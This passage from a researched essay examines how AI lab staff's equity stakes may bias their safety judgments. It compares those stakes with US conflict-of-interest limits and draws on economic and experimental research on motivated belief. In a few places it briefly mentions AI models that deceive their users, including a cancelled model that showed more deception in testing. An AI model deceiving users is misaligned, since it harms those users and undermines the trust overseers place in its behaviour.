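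More details of executives' outside investments may emerge when OpenAI goes public, which investors now expect in 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. US rules require a prospectus to describe dealings worth more than $120,000 in which an executive or director has a material interest.

### Other labs

Musk's interests overlap at least as much as Altman's. Tesla sold xAI about $198 million of large Megapack batteries in 2024, when Musk ran both companies, according to Tesla's filings. He was also on both sides of xAI's merger with SpaceX. Altman testified that Musk had wanted OpenAI to merge with Tesla years earlier, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

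Most of Mark Zuckerberg's wealth is in Meta shares. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, is more like Altman. He founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and stayed on its board after Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of it and hired him in 2025. Demis Hassabis runs both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet also owns. Whether he personally holds shares in Isomorphic is not public.

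No one at Anthropic is known to hold outside investments on the scale of Altman's, and its founders' known wealth is nearly all Anthropic stock. Vas Narasimhan, an Anthropic director, runs a drug company, and Anthropic sells its models to the drug industry. A customer's chief executive might want lower prices or faster access, which are different pressures from those on a founder.

Altman may really be unusual, since he spent years running a startup incubator and investing in its companies. He is also the only one of these executives whom an opposing lawyer has recently questioned in open court about his outside holdings.

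AI companies themselves acquire financial interests in their suppliers. The Information named OpenAI among the winners from the Cerebras listing. OpenAI also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, in the power and data-centre developer SB Energy. The Wall Street Journal put their value at $5.5 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI issued warrants worth US$5.5 billion in SB Energy, WSJ reports*, though Reuters could not verify this. Any employee with OpenAI stock therefore has a small indirect interest in more data centres being built.

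### Which judgments these holdings could distort

Holdings in chip and power companies bear most directly on executives' judgments about how much computing and electricity AI will need, how soon, and who should supply it. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's stake in Helion Energy draws scrutiny* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes on securing energy and computing power. While doing this work, he chaired the board of Helion, a fusion company, until March 2026. A forecast that OpenAI could use 50 gigawatts from Helion would make his shares more valuable, and no one can check it for years.

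The connection to estimates of danger is weaker and depends on that forecast. OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra probably made little difference to Helion, whose first plant is still under construction and has Microsoft as its customer. But a five-year ban on training larger models could sharply reduce demand for new power stations, so someone with billions of dollars invested in one has a reason to find the arguments for such a ban unconvincing. A stake in a drug company like Retro would bias its owner differently, toward optimism about what AI can do for medicine.

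An executive's outside investments can also influence safety decisions through the contracts a lab signs. By mid-2026, OpenAI had reportedly committed to buying $665 billion of chips, energy and data centres. A company with commitments that large needs revenue to meet them, so delaying a model becomes more expensive for everyone who works there. If an executive's outside holdings led a lab to sign for more than it needed, the pressure on its safety decisions would last long after he sold his shares or recused himself. No evidence shows that Altman's holdings had this effect at OpenAI, which had plenty of other reasons to buy computing power.

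In September 2026 Altman agreed with Dario Amodei that the industry should pace the development of its most capable models. He also said that safety rather than business pressure must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). These statements are only weak evidence against the idea that his investments dictate his views, because a lab can release models more slowly while still building data centres at full speed. Supporting a limit on computing power would put much more of his own money at risk.

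## How do these stakes compare with the limits other fields set?

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute, bars executive-branch employees from taking part in official matters in which they have a financial interest, including by making recommendations. If Sam Altman ran a US government agency, this law would have forbidden him to suggest that the agency invest in Helion. Doctors who run drug trials, analysts who rate bonds and accountants who audit companies also face limits. The highest of the main limits is $50,000, while the average Anthropic employee's equity was worth about $43 million at the listing price.

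### Federal employees and advisers

Under section 208, a stake of any size disqualifies an employee unless an exemption or waiver applies. The statute lets the Office of Government Ethics exempt interests that are "too remote or too inconsequential" to affect an employee's integrity, in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations. For a matter that directly involves a company, the exemption covers up to $15,000 of publicly traded securities. The holdings of a spouse and minor children count toward that limit.

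The office raised the limit from $5,000 to $15,000 in its *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002). In one of the document's examples, an employee and his spouse each own $8,000 of stock in a company bidding for a contract. He may not evaluate the bids because their combined holding exceeds the limit. In another, an employee owns stock in a contractor he monitors, and its value rises to $17,500. He must step aside, get a waiver or sell the excess, and he may give his broker a standing order to sell whenever the holding passes $15,000.

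The limit is $25,000 when the company is not a party to the matter but would be affected by it. A member of a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee may therefore review a new lung cancer drug while owning $20,000 of stock in the maker of its only competitor. Under the same limit, a federal employee with $1 million in Anthropic shares could not judge an OpenAI model whose release would affect Anthropic's sales. The bar holds even if the matter is too small to move the share price, because the Office of Government Ethics applies it to anything with a "direct and predictable effect" on the company's finances.

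Most members of FDA advisory committees are outside doctors and academics, and many have ties to drug companies. The agency can waive section 208 for a member if its need for that person's expertise outweighs the potential conflict. FDA guidance from 2008 generally ruled out waivers for anyone with more than $50,000 in affected companies. Researchers have since compared the votes of members with and without ties.

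Some agencies are stricter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, bans certain employees from owning any stock in commercial banks, and they can't use the $15,000 exemption.

### Researchers, analysts and auditors

The lowest dollar limit applies to scientists funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health. They must tell their university or other employer about a stake in a related listed company once the value of the shares plus the past year's payments from that company exceeds $5,000. They must report any equity in a related unlisted company. Part 50 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) sets out these definitions for grants, and *Responsible Prospective Contractors* (2011) repeats them for contracts.

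Researchers disclose the stake to an official at their institution, who decides whether it could directly and significantly affect the research. If it could, the institution must write a management plan, which might involve a public statement of the conflict, an independent monitor, a change of staff or a sale of the shares. If a researcher failed to disclose a conflict, the institution must review the work for bias within 120 days of establishing the breach.

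The limit is ten times higher for clinical investigators, the doctors who conduct trials of new drugs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998), a company applying to the FDA must report any investigator's stake of more than $50,000 in the trial's sponsor, or any stake at all if the sponsor is unlisted. It must also report payments above $25,000 beyond the cost of the research. A reported stake doesn't disqualify the doctor. The FDA considers both the size of the stake and the design of the trial, since blinding, or having someone else measure the results, may be enough protection. If it still has doubts, it can audit the data, request another study or refuse to rely on the trial.

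Credit analysts and auditors may not own securities in the companies they rate or audit. Rule 17g-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission bars a registered rating agency from rating a company if an analyst who worked on the rating, or anyone who approved it, directly owns the company's securities. Under the commission's Regulation S-X, an accounting firm is no longer independent if anyone on the audit team, or an immediate family member, owns a single share in the client. The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal is looser, barring only lead auditors from holding the lab's stock.

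The table compares these limits with two stakes, the mean at Anthropic and $1 million. Hill's model suggests that 96% of the staff had stakes above $1 million at the listing.

| Who the limit covers | Limit for a listed company | What a larger stake triggers | $43 million ÷ limit | $1 million ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service researchers | $5,000, including payments | Disclosure to the institution, then possibly a management plan or sale | 8,600 | 200 |
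| Federal employees, company is a party | $15,000 | Recusal, waiver or sale | 2,867 | 67 |
| Federal employees, company is affected but not a party | $25,000 | Recusal, waiver or sale | 1,720 | 40 |
| Clinical investigators | $50,000 | Report to the FDA, which may audit or disregard the trial | 860 | 20 |
| FDA advisory committee members (2008 guidance) | $50,000 across affected companies | Usually no waiver, so no part in the meeting | 860 | 20 |
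| Credit analysts | $0 | The agency may not issue the rating | No ratio | No ratio |
| Auditors | $0 | The firm is not independent and cannot do the audit | No ratio | No ratio |

Inflation doesn't change the comparison much. US prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so adjusting the clinical investigators' limit would cut the multiple from 860 to about 430. The rules are stricter about shares in unlisted companies than the table suggests. A federal employee with a few OpenAI shares could not use the $15,000 exemption, because it covers only publicly traded stock. Its list of covered securities also omits stock options and restricted stock units.

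### Why the limits are so low

A low limit is easy to follow. The employee with $17,500 of stock can sell $2,500 of it, or his agency can give the contract to a colleague. If he keeps all the stock and still handles the contract, the public has to trust a decision it can't easily check. Section 208 is also meant to prevent the appearance of a conflict, which a stake can create even if its owner is scrupulous.

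The dollar limits don't mark the point at which money starts to bias judgment, and the agencies' revisions suggest that nobody knows where that point is. The ethics office tripled its limit in 2002. The FDA proposed a $5,000 trigger for clinical investigators in 1994, according to The Gray Sheet's *Clinical investigator financial disclosure final rule sets $25,000 payment, $50,000 equity threshold*, but settled on thresholds five times as high for payments and ten times as high for equity. The Public Health Service lowered its limit from $10,000 (Federal Register, 2011) to $5,000 in 2011. A stake 8,600 times the limit is therefore large enough to need attention, but the ratio does not measure how biased the stake's owner is.

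A lab could not simply adopt the $15,000 limit. Nearly everyone who knows its models well owns its stock, and vesting rules and lockups prevent many of them from selling. If they all stepped aside, almost nobody would be left to test a model or decide on its release.

### Makers and judges

The limits apply to people who judge something made by others. A drug company's chemists may own any amount of its stock. The FDA requires the company to identify which clinical investigators it employs, but not to report what they own. The Public Health Service rules likewise exempt a researcher's stake in their own employer if it is a for-profit company. An Anthropic scientist with a federal health grant would have to disclose $6,000 of stock in a drug company related to the work, but not $43 million of stock in Anthropic.

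These exclusions make sense when someone else makes the final decision. The FDA decides whether a drug goes on sale, and it already knows that the company's employees want approval. Much of the work at an AI lab fits this pattern. An engineer who trains a model is helping to make the product, and so is a red-team member who finds faults for colleagues to fix.

The pattern doesn't hold at release, because no US agency has to approve a frontier model before a lab sells it. The lab sets its own danger thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it filled both of the roles that a drug's sponsor and the FDA fill separately. Lab staff also act as judges when they advise legislators or publish estimates of the odds of catastrophe, because their audience takes these as expert opinions rather than sales claims.

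Drug companies, like AI labs, judge their own products. They decide which compounds to drop and when to stop a trial, and the FDA works largely from data they supply. But the FDA can demand more data or another trial before a drug reaches patients. In the US, an AI lab largely chooses what to put in its system card, and nobody can hold up a launch until the lab supplies more information.

Anthropic has partly separated the two roles. The trustees who can elect most of its board are, like auditors, supposed to have no financial stake. The directors own stock, as directors of most companies do, and even the smaller holdings, those of Reed Hastings and Christopher Liddell, are 52 times the federal limit.

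### Outsiders who judge AI

The US government's main tester of frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Its staff are federal employees, so section 208 applies to them. A tester could own $15,000 of Anthropic stock and still evaluate an Anthropic model, but would need a waiver to evaluate an OpenAI model if they owned even one OpenAI share. In August 2026, the ethics office's *Public Participation Opportunities* page listed no plan to change the $15,000 limit. The page recorded a new rule in July that excuses certain career employees from ethics reporting, which could make breaches of section 208 harder to spot.

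Section 208 covers personal finances but not an agency's own incentives. The Commerce Department expects CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That duty could make its staff reluctant to publicise a danger in an American model, even if none of them owned shares.

CAISI has struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns lost the job in the spring of 2026 after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account relayed in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Section 208 would not disqualify someone merely for a former job. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Many of the people best able to test frontier models have worked at the companies that build them, so an administration that also rules out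 former employees has few candidates left.

The government has been more lenient in another programme, the Tech Force, which recruits technologists on leave from private companies. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that they may keep their unvested stock units while they serve. A different statute, section 209, restricts outside pay for government work. The Office of Personnel Management's *Pounding the Rock at OPM* argues that such stock is pay for work done in earlier years, and the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) agrees that the stock's vesting does not, on its face, violate section 209. Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, objected that recruits "may still be beholden to an outside employer".

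The Justice Department's opinion leaves section 208 in force. If Lena joined the Tech Force at month 24, she would bring $960,000 of unvested equity that she could not sell. She would have to get a waiver, give up the money, or stay out of anything affecting her lab, in which case the government would lose her help on the company she knows best.

European rules are less specific about amounts. The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel that can alert the European Commission's AI Office to dangerous models. Article 68 requires the panel's experts to be independent of any AI provider and to publicly declare their interests, but it sets no monetary limit. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute are civil servants, who must declare any shares they could use their position to benefit and must follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them. The civil service code that imposes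 these duties has no fixed limit either.

Section 208 does not cover members of Congress, who would have to pass any federal law on AI. Members must report securities trades above $1,000 within 45 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Limit Member of Congress Financial Activities* (2026), which analyses bills that would restrict members further. For now, a senator who bought $1 million of Anthropic stock and reported the purchase could generally vote on a bill to license frontier models.

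## Why would a shareholder underrate a catastrophe that would also harm them?

A doctor who owns shares in a drug company rarely takes the drug, so if it kills patients, he loses money but not his life. An AI lab employee who owns shares in the lab would probably die in a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, and her shares would be worthless. Many people therefore conclude that lab staff have every reason to judge this risk correctly, however much stock they own. In the dialogue *People will try to make ASI*, a character called Bob makes this objection about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. He says, "People won't build ASI if it would kill them."

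No shareholder profits from the catastrophe itself, but shareholders decide beforehand, when they can still gain money if all goes well. Suppose Lena's stake in her lab is worth $1 million, and the lab is considering a release that would raise the share price by 25% if it causes no disaster. If the chance of a disaster that wipes out the company is *p*, her stake has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × $1.25 million after the release. That is more than $1 million whenever *p* is below 20%, so someone who cared only about the stake would favour the release even at a 19% chance of disaster.

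A share can't fall below zero, so a shareholder loses the same amount of money on their stake whether the lab goes bankrupt or humanity goes extinct. If they fear extinction more, it is because they value their own life and other people's.

### How much risk could the money repay?

US agencies use a measure called the value of a statistical life to estimate how people trade money against small risks of death. The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value is $10 million. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million.

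At that rate, a person would want $142,000 to accept an extra 1% chance of death. The middle column below applies that rate to three stakes, the largest of which is the mean stake at Anthropic's listing price. The right-hand column adjusts for a tenth million dollars mattering less than the first.

| Stake gained | Risk of death it repays at $14.2 million | Risk it repays if extra money matters less and less |
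|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 7% | 5% |
| $10 million | 70% | 20% |
| $43 million | 303%, which is impossible | 30% |

The right-hand column uses invented assumptions that Lena would have $2 million to live on for the rest of her life without the stake, and that each doubling of that sum adds the same amount to the value she puts on being alive. Life with $2 million must score 7.1 on this scale to match the official figure for tiny risks. Life with $12 million then scores 7.1 + ln 6, or 8.9. She breaks even when (1 − *p*) × 8.9 = 7.1, so *p* is about 20%.

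None of these percentages measures what lab staff would accept. The EPA uses the method for changes in risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, and it warns that the result is not what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million for the official figure, which would put the first entry in the middle column anywhere between 5% and 15%.

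Rich people may also demand much more money to accept a given risk of death. Kearsley's projections assume that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income as the country grows richer. If the same were true between individuals, someone with ten times the average income would need ten times the pay, and $10 million would compensate them for a 7% risk instead of 70%. Still, even the cautious estimates are in whole percentage points, and most people would call a 5% chance of death alarming. An owner who would die in a catastrophe might still accept the gamble.

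Lena also bears only a tiny part of the harm. By the official figure, an extra one-in-a-million chance that everyone on Earth dies costs her about $14. Across eight billion people, the same chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, at a cost of about $114 billion. (A US figure exaggerates the dollar total for the world, but it doesn't change the number of deaths.) People do care about others, and the EPA notes that they often pay more to reduce a risk that other people share. But Lena would have to care a great deal about strangers for even a hundredth of that $114 billion to count in her decision.

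Ordinary industries have the same mismatch between private gain and public harm. Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* gives the example of an AI system that mines coal aggressively, which could profit the mining company in the short term but harm everyone, including the company's own people, in the long run.

These reasons explain why someone might accept a risk they had estimated correctly. Someone who accepts a 5% chance of death for $1 million has not underrated the risk. A person's estimate would become too low only if a mistaken belief left them better off than an accurate one.

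### Why a false belief can be cheap

Suppose Lena thinks that her lab's next model is dangerous, and that objecting loudly would give her a 10% chance of losing her job and her $960,000 in unvested equity. Her expected loss in equity is $96,000. By the official figure, objecting would be worth it for her personally only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. One engineer among thousands is unlikely to have that much influence. If her objection cut the chance by one in a million, it would be worth $14 to her.

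*Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a book that predicts human extinction from superhuman AI, applies this reasoning to lab staff. An engineer may expect everyone to die, think that their own work barely changes the odds, and enjoy the salary and status in the meantime. Many people would be uncomfortable doing the job with that expectation and would find it easier to believe that the danger is small.

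The economist Bryan Caplan's theory of rational irrationality describes when people allow themselves irrational beliefs. He developed it to explain voters. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who is wrong about economic policy gets the same government as one who is right. *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* (Caplan, 2001) argues that ignorance alone can't explain political and religious opinions, because people hold them with systematic bias and great certainty. In an article for the History News Network, Caplan compares irrationality to pears, which people consume less of as the price rises. The price of irrationality is the harm the error does to the person who makes it, which is almost nothing for a voter.

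Caplan (2006), in *Why Not Irrationality*, quotes the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman's objection that incentives cannot explain false beliefs, because nobody needs an incentive to believe what he thinks is true. It is indeed hard to see how Lena could decide to believe that the risk is 3% while thinking it is 10%. But Caplan's book *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Is Your Rationality on Standby?*, suggests that people can keep their rationality on "standby" and believe whatever feels best until an error would be dangerous to them. They need not see the truth first and then discard it.

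Lena could therefore test her code carefully and, the same afternoon, be careless about the risk of extinction. Her code will fail in front of her colleagues if she wrongly believes that it works, but nothing will happen to her that day or that year if she wrongly believes that the risk of extinction is 3%. She can go on believing it without ever rejecting an argument for 10%, because she never examines one closely.

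Caplan's theory explains why a comfortable belief does its holder little harm, and *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) explains what the holder gains from it. In the paper's model, people are happier now if they expect a good future, but optimism also leads them to make worse decisions. Their beliefs best balance this happiness against the harm from worse decisions over their lifetime. Brunnermeier and Parker treat this process as subconscious, so people don't know that they are biased.

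A little optimism always leaves a person better off than none in this kind of trade-off. Suppose Lena should ideally spend 20 hours a week on safety checks, and falling short harms her by the square of the hours missed. Suppose too that the optimism behind each missed hour cheers her up by 10. If she misses one hour, she gains 10 and loses 1. If she misses five, she gains 50 and loses 25, which is the best she can do, and if she misses ten, she gains 100 and loses 100. The first missed hour does so little harm because a decision close to the best one is nearly as good.

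Brunnermeier and Parker apply the model to investors, who come to overestimate the return on what they own and to prefer assets with lottery-like payoffs. Stock options in a private AI lab fit that description. They also summarise a 1982 model by George Akerlof and William Dickens in which workers knowingly choose a hazardous industry, then play down its hazards to avoid feeling afraid, and may fail to buy safety equipment as a result. The workers in this model underrate the danger even though they would be the ones injured.

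The same paper partly supports Bob's view. In its model, people's beliefs become more accurate as mistakes become more harmful to them, and no mistake would be more harmful than one that led to extinction. But what matters is how much Lena's own belief changes her future. If the catastrophe is equally likely whether she believes the risk is 3% or 10%, her error does her almost no harm, even though the catastrophe would kill her. So the protection Bob expects should work best for people whose decisions change the outcome.

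### How denial spreads, and when it corrects itself

Lena also works among people who own the same stock and receive the same news. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a group like this, in which each member can face bad news or explain it away. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the model works.

Five colleagues own equal shares in a project. If the project is sound, each person who works on it adds 20 to everyone's payoff, so everyone gets 100 when all five work. If it is unsound, each person who works on it subtracts 20 from everyone's payoff. The effort of working lowers the worker's own payoff by 10. They start out 80% confident that the project is sound, and then they all see the same news about whether it is. While they wait for the outcome, each of them feels hope or dread equal to a quarter of the payoff they expect.

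The news is bad. The table gives Lena's total score, which depends on what the other four do.

| | Lena accepts the news and stops | Lena denies it and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The other four accept it and stop | 0 | −5 |
| The other four deny it and carry on | −100 | −95 |

If the others stop, Lena can stop too and lose nothing. If she explains the news away, she loses 10 in effort and another 20 from her own work. She gains 25 from hope, because a person who usually faces facts trusts her own cheerful conclusion and expects the full 100. Her total is −5, so she does better to accept the news.

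If the others carry on, stopping no longer saves her. She loses 80 from their work and another 20 from dreading the outcome, for a total of −100. If she joins them, she loses 10 to effort and 100 to the outcome. Everyone in this group habitually ignores bad news, so her own reassurance is weak evidence, and her confidence returns only to the original 80%. She therefore expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, and the hope this gives her adds 15. Her total is −95, so denial now leaves her better off.

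Lena has the same information and character in both cases, and only her colleagues' behaviour has changed. The group can settle into either pattern, although everyone scores 0 in one and −95 in the other. Other people's denial makes the truth worse and therefore more tempting to avoid, a mechanism Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion".

The result depends on how much hope and dread matter. In this example, if people felt less than about 21% of their expected payoff in advance, all five would face the news. Above 30%, all five would deny it. Both patterns are possible in between, and Bénabou shows that such a range exists only when

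(1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) < (1 − *a*)(−*L*).

Here *q* is the initial confidence that the project is sound, *H* and *L* are the project's values when it is sound and unsound, and *a* is the share of a person's payoff that depends on their own work. The right-hand side is the damage that other people's denial does to each member. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 100 = 80 and the left-hand side is 0.2 × 200 = 40.

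When the bad news is milder, each person's denial weakens the others' incentive to deny it. Suppose that even an unsound project adds 4 to everyone's payoff for each person who works on it. If the others stop, Lena gains 19 by denying the news. If they carry on, she gains only 15, because their work makes the truth easier to bear. Denial also helps the group, since each worker spends 10 and creates 20 for the five of them together. Bénabou calls this group morale, and it may explain why optimism helps a young company until its projects become dangerous.

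If its product could cause a catastrophe, a frontier lab looks more like the first case than the second. Bénabou expects denial to be most likely in companies working on new and complex technology with large profits and a small chance of disaster, especially when employees can't easily leave or sell. Denial also spreads downward from managers, because their mistakes affect subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes affect them. Very bad news can end the denial, but if the group's members depend on each other closely enough, it can instead push people who had been realistic into denial.

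The model's reasoning is stronger than the evidence for it. Bénabou wrote in 2013 that no formal study had examined motivated beliefs at the level of a company, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries. He notes that Enron's employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock and that most never sold, though they could have at nearly any time. But some may simply have trusted the published accounts, which were false. The evidence is also skewed because inquiries follow disasters and rarely examine companies whose optimism was justified.

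### When equity rewards caution

Most AI failures would hurt a lab's owners financially without killing them. A model might leak customers' data, help criminals break into a bank, or deceive its users, and the lab's shares could fall within hours. Anyone with a large stake therefore has a strong reason to prevent such failures. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is as consistent with this financial motive as with concern for public safety, since a model that shows more deception is also a commercial liability.

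The share price reflects what an accident costs the company, though, which can be far less than it costs everyone else. Suppose an accident does $50 billion of damage to outsiders, and the lab responsible, worth $1 trillion, loses $5 billion in value through lawsuits and lost customers. The shares fall 0.5%, and a $1 million stake loses $5,000. If the delay needed to prevent the accident would have cut the share price by 2%, it would have cost the same owner $20,000. The price also doesn't fall until investors learn about a fault, so an owner can benefit from keeping it quiet as well as from fixing it.

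Vesting and lockups make employees wait for their money, which should make them care about next year's problems as well as next week's launch. But these schedules mostly run for months or a few years, so an employee who expects a catastrophe in the 2030s can sell long before then. In Bénabou's model, restrictions on selling also make denial more likely, because they tie people's fates together. A lockup could make Lena more careful about a bug that will embarrass the lab in six months, but less willing to think about a danger that threatens the whole company.

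The argument that one person's belief changes nothing is much weaker for founders. Anthropic's seven founders control a majority of the votes on most matters, so if they misjudge a risk, their mistake could decide whether the company trains or releases a model. By Caplan's account, this is when people should start to think rationally about the question. Value-of-life calculations give no clear answer about what the founders would then do. At the standard value of a life, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $142,000 to a founder, while a 1% fall in the share price costs about $200 million. If the value of a life rises in proportion to wealth, the same cut could be worth more than $1 billion to them, and they should gladly accept the fall.

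Founders may also doubt that their own choices would change the outcome. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the heads of AI companies are scared of what they are building but generally don't believe that anyone can stop the race, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. A chief executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway is in much the same position as Lena, since stopping would cost billions and, as they see it, barely change the odds. Krueger thinks they are wrong, because governments could restrict the supply of advanced chips. If he is right, the belief that the race is unstoppable is a mistake that suits whoever is winning.

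Equity should therefore make people more cautious about harms that would happen soon, be traced to their own lab and drive away its customers. These include reliability failures, security breaches and crude misuse, at least while the company is deciding what to fix. Equity should make people more optimistic about the odds of extinction, dangers that would arrive after they have sold their shares, and damage the company won't have to pay for. This optimism should be strongest on questions where a single employee's answer changes nothing, and on whether the industry needs a pause or stricter laws, since either could immediately lower the share price.

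Shareholders have mixed incentives when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. If terrorists used a lab's model to make a biological weapon, and investigators proved it, the lab might not survive, so its owners have good reason to guard against an obvious danger. But the most they can lose on their shares is their whole stake, whether the attack kills a thousand people or a hundred million. When a test result falls near the threshold, the cost of a delay is certain and immediate, so owners have a financial reason to read the result as safe.

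## Does a stake change what people believe, or only what they say?

A lab employee who reads a borderline test result as safe may believe it or may only be saying so. A survey of lab staff can't show whether her shares influenced that reading, because people choose where to work and their existing views may affect the choice. Research on lawyers has the same weakness. Practicing lawyers overrate their own clients' chances, but the legal scholar Spamann (2024) notes that they also choose which side to work for.

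Assigning sides or stakes at random removes the selection effect, but people in either group could still be lying. To check, experimenters ask for a private answer and pay a bonus if it is accurate. Suppose a student playing the plaintiff in a mock lawsuit thinks the judge's award has a 40% chance of being close to $35,000 and a 10% chance of being close to $60,000. If the bonus is $1, writing $60,000 instead of $35,000 costs her 30 cents on average and gains her nothing, because her opponent never sees the answer. If plaintiffs still guess higher than defendants, most of them probably believe what they write. The method fails if someone cares more about looking consistent than about 30 cents, so some researchers also test much larger bonuses.

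### The motorcycle case

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave 94 pairs of students 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a settlement. Autor's lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), give the terms. Every $10,000 of the settlement was worth $1 in real money, and delay cost both students legal fees. If they failed to agree, the real judge's award of $30,560 applied. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and earned $1 if the guess was within $5,000.

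Half the pairs learned their roles before they read the file. The other half learned them only after reading the file and making their guesses. The table gives the results, along with those of a follow-up that used the same case.

| Experiment and condition | Plaintiffs' average guess minus defendants' | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1995, role known before reading | $18,555 | 28% |
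| 1995, role learned after guessing | $6,936 | 6% |
| 1997, role known before reading | $21,783 | 35% |
| 1997, role known, then listed weaknesses of own case | $4,676 | 4% |

Students who guessed before they had a role could not have slanted their guesses, so the $6,936 gap between them must be chance. Pairs who had known their roles from the start failed to settle more than four times as often as the other pairs. Bluffing cannot explain that difference, because every pair had the same reasons to bluff once the bargaining began. The students who knew their roles had read the same 27 pages differently, and Autor suggests that people find it easier to slant their reading than to abandon an unslanted estimate later. A lab employee is in the same position as the students who knew their roles from the start, since she knows about her equity before she sees any test results.

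The students were inexperienced and playing for a few dollars, and the original estimate of the effect was probably too large. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers, pairs who knew their roles before reading still settled less often, but the difference was "substantially smaller".

The follow-up, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted toward their course grades. Some students had to write down the weaknesses of their own case before guessing the award. This cut the average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses by almost 80%. With so few pairs, though, the true remaining gap could have been anywhere from zero to about $16,000. The instructions also told students that judges' awards often disappoint both sides, so some may have adjusted their guesses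 in response to that cue.

Warning people about the bias did much less. In earlier work by the same group, students who learned about the bias expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think themselves immune, and the gap did not shrink. A lab might therefore gain less from training staff to recognise motivated reasoning than from requiring the team behind a launch to write the case against launching.

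### Experts and auditors

Training, experience and ethical codes may not stop professionals from favouring the side that hires them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same set of sex offenders' files and score the offenders on two standard risk instruments. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group gave higher risk scores. The gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations. A gap of that size means the average prosecution expert scored an offender as more dangerous than about 80% of the defence experts did.

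According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the gap was much wider on the more subjective of the two instruments. A lab's safety tests also differ in how subjective they are. A model either solves a set of hacking problems or doesn't, but someone has to judge whether its behaviour in a simulated conversation was deceptive.

The experts' fees did not depend on their scores, so the study shows an effect of allegiance but gives little evidence about whether the amount of money matters. The experts also received no bonus for accuracy, and some may have knowingly skewed their scores to please the client. The study had no comparison group of experts without a client, so it can't show which side's scores were further from the truth.

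Auditors showed a smaller effect. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five invented cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Auditors told that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those told they worked for an outside investor. The first group's own valuations also favoured the company more, but the paper treats that difference as statistically insignificant. It gives a p-value of 0.081, but the reported test statistic implies about 0.046, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

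The effect on approvals is modest, but the experiment put little pressure on the auditors. They read a sentence about who had hired them and never met a client. They also had reason to guard against bias, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

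### Money or loyalty?

Moore and colleagues also ran two experiments that tried to separate the effect of money from the effect of having a side. In one, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of an invented company and an adviser to each. Everyone read the same information. Each adviser gave their client advice that both clients saw, then sent the experimenters a private valuation. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of the $14 million set by a panel of eight professors.

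Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers seem to have believed these figures, since exaggerating could only lose them the bonus. They also underestimated how far their valuations had shifted. Buyers' advisers gave valuations that averaged $4.2 million below the professors', but they thought their role had lowered their figure by only about $130,000.

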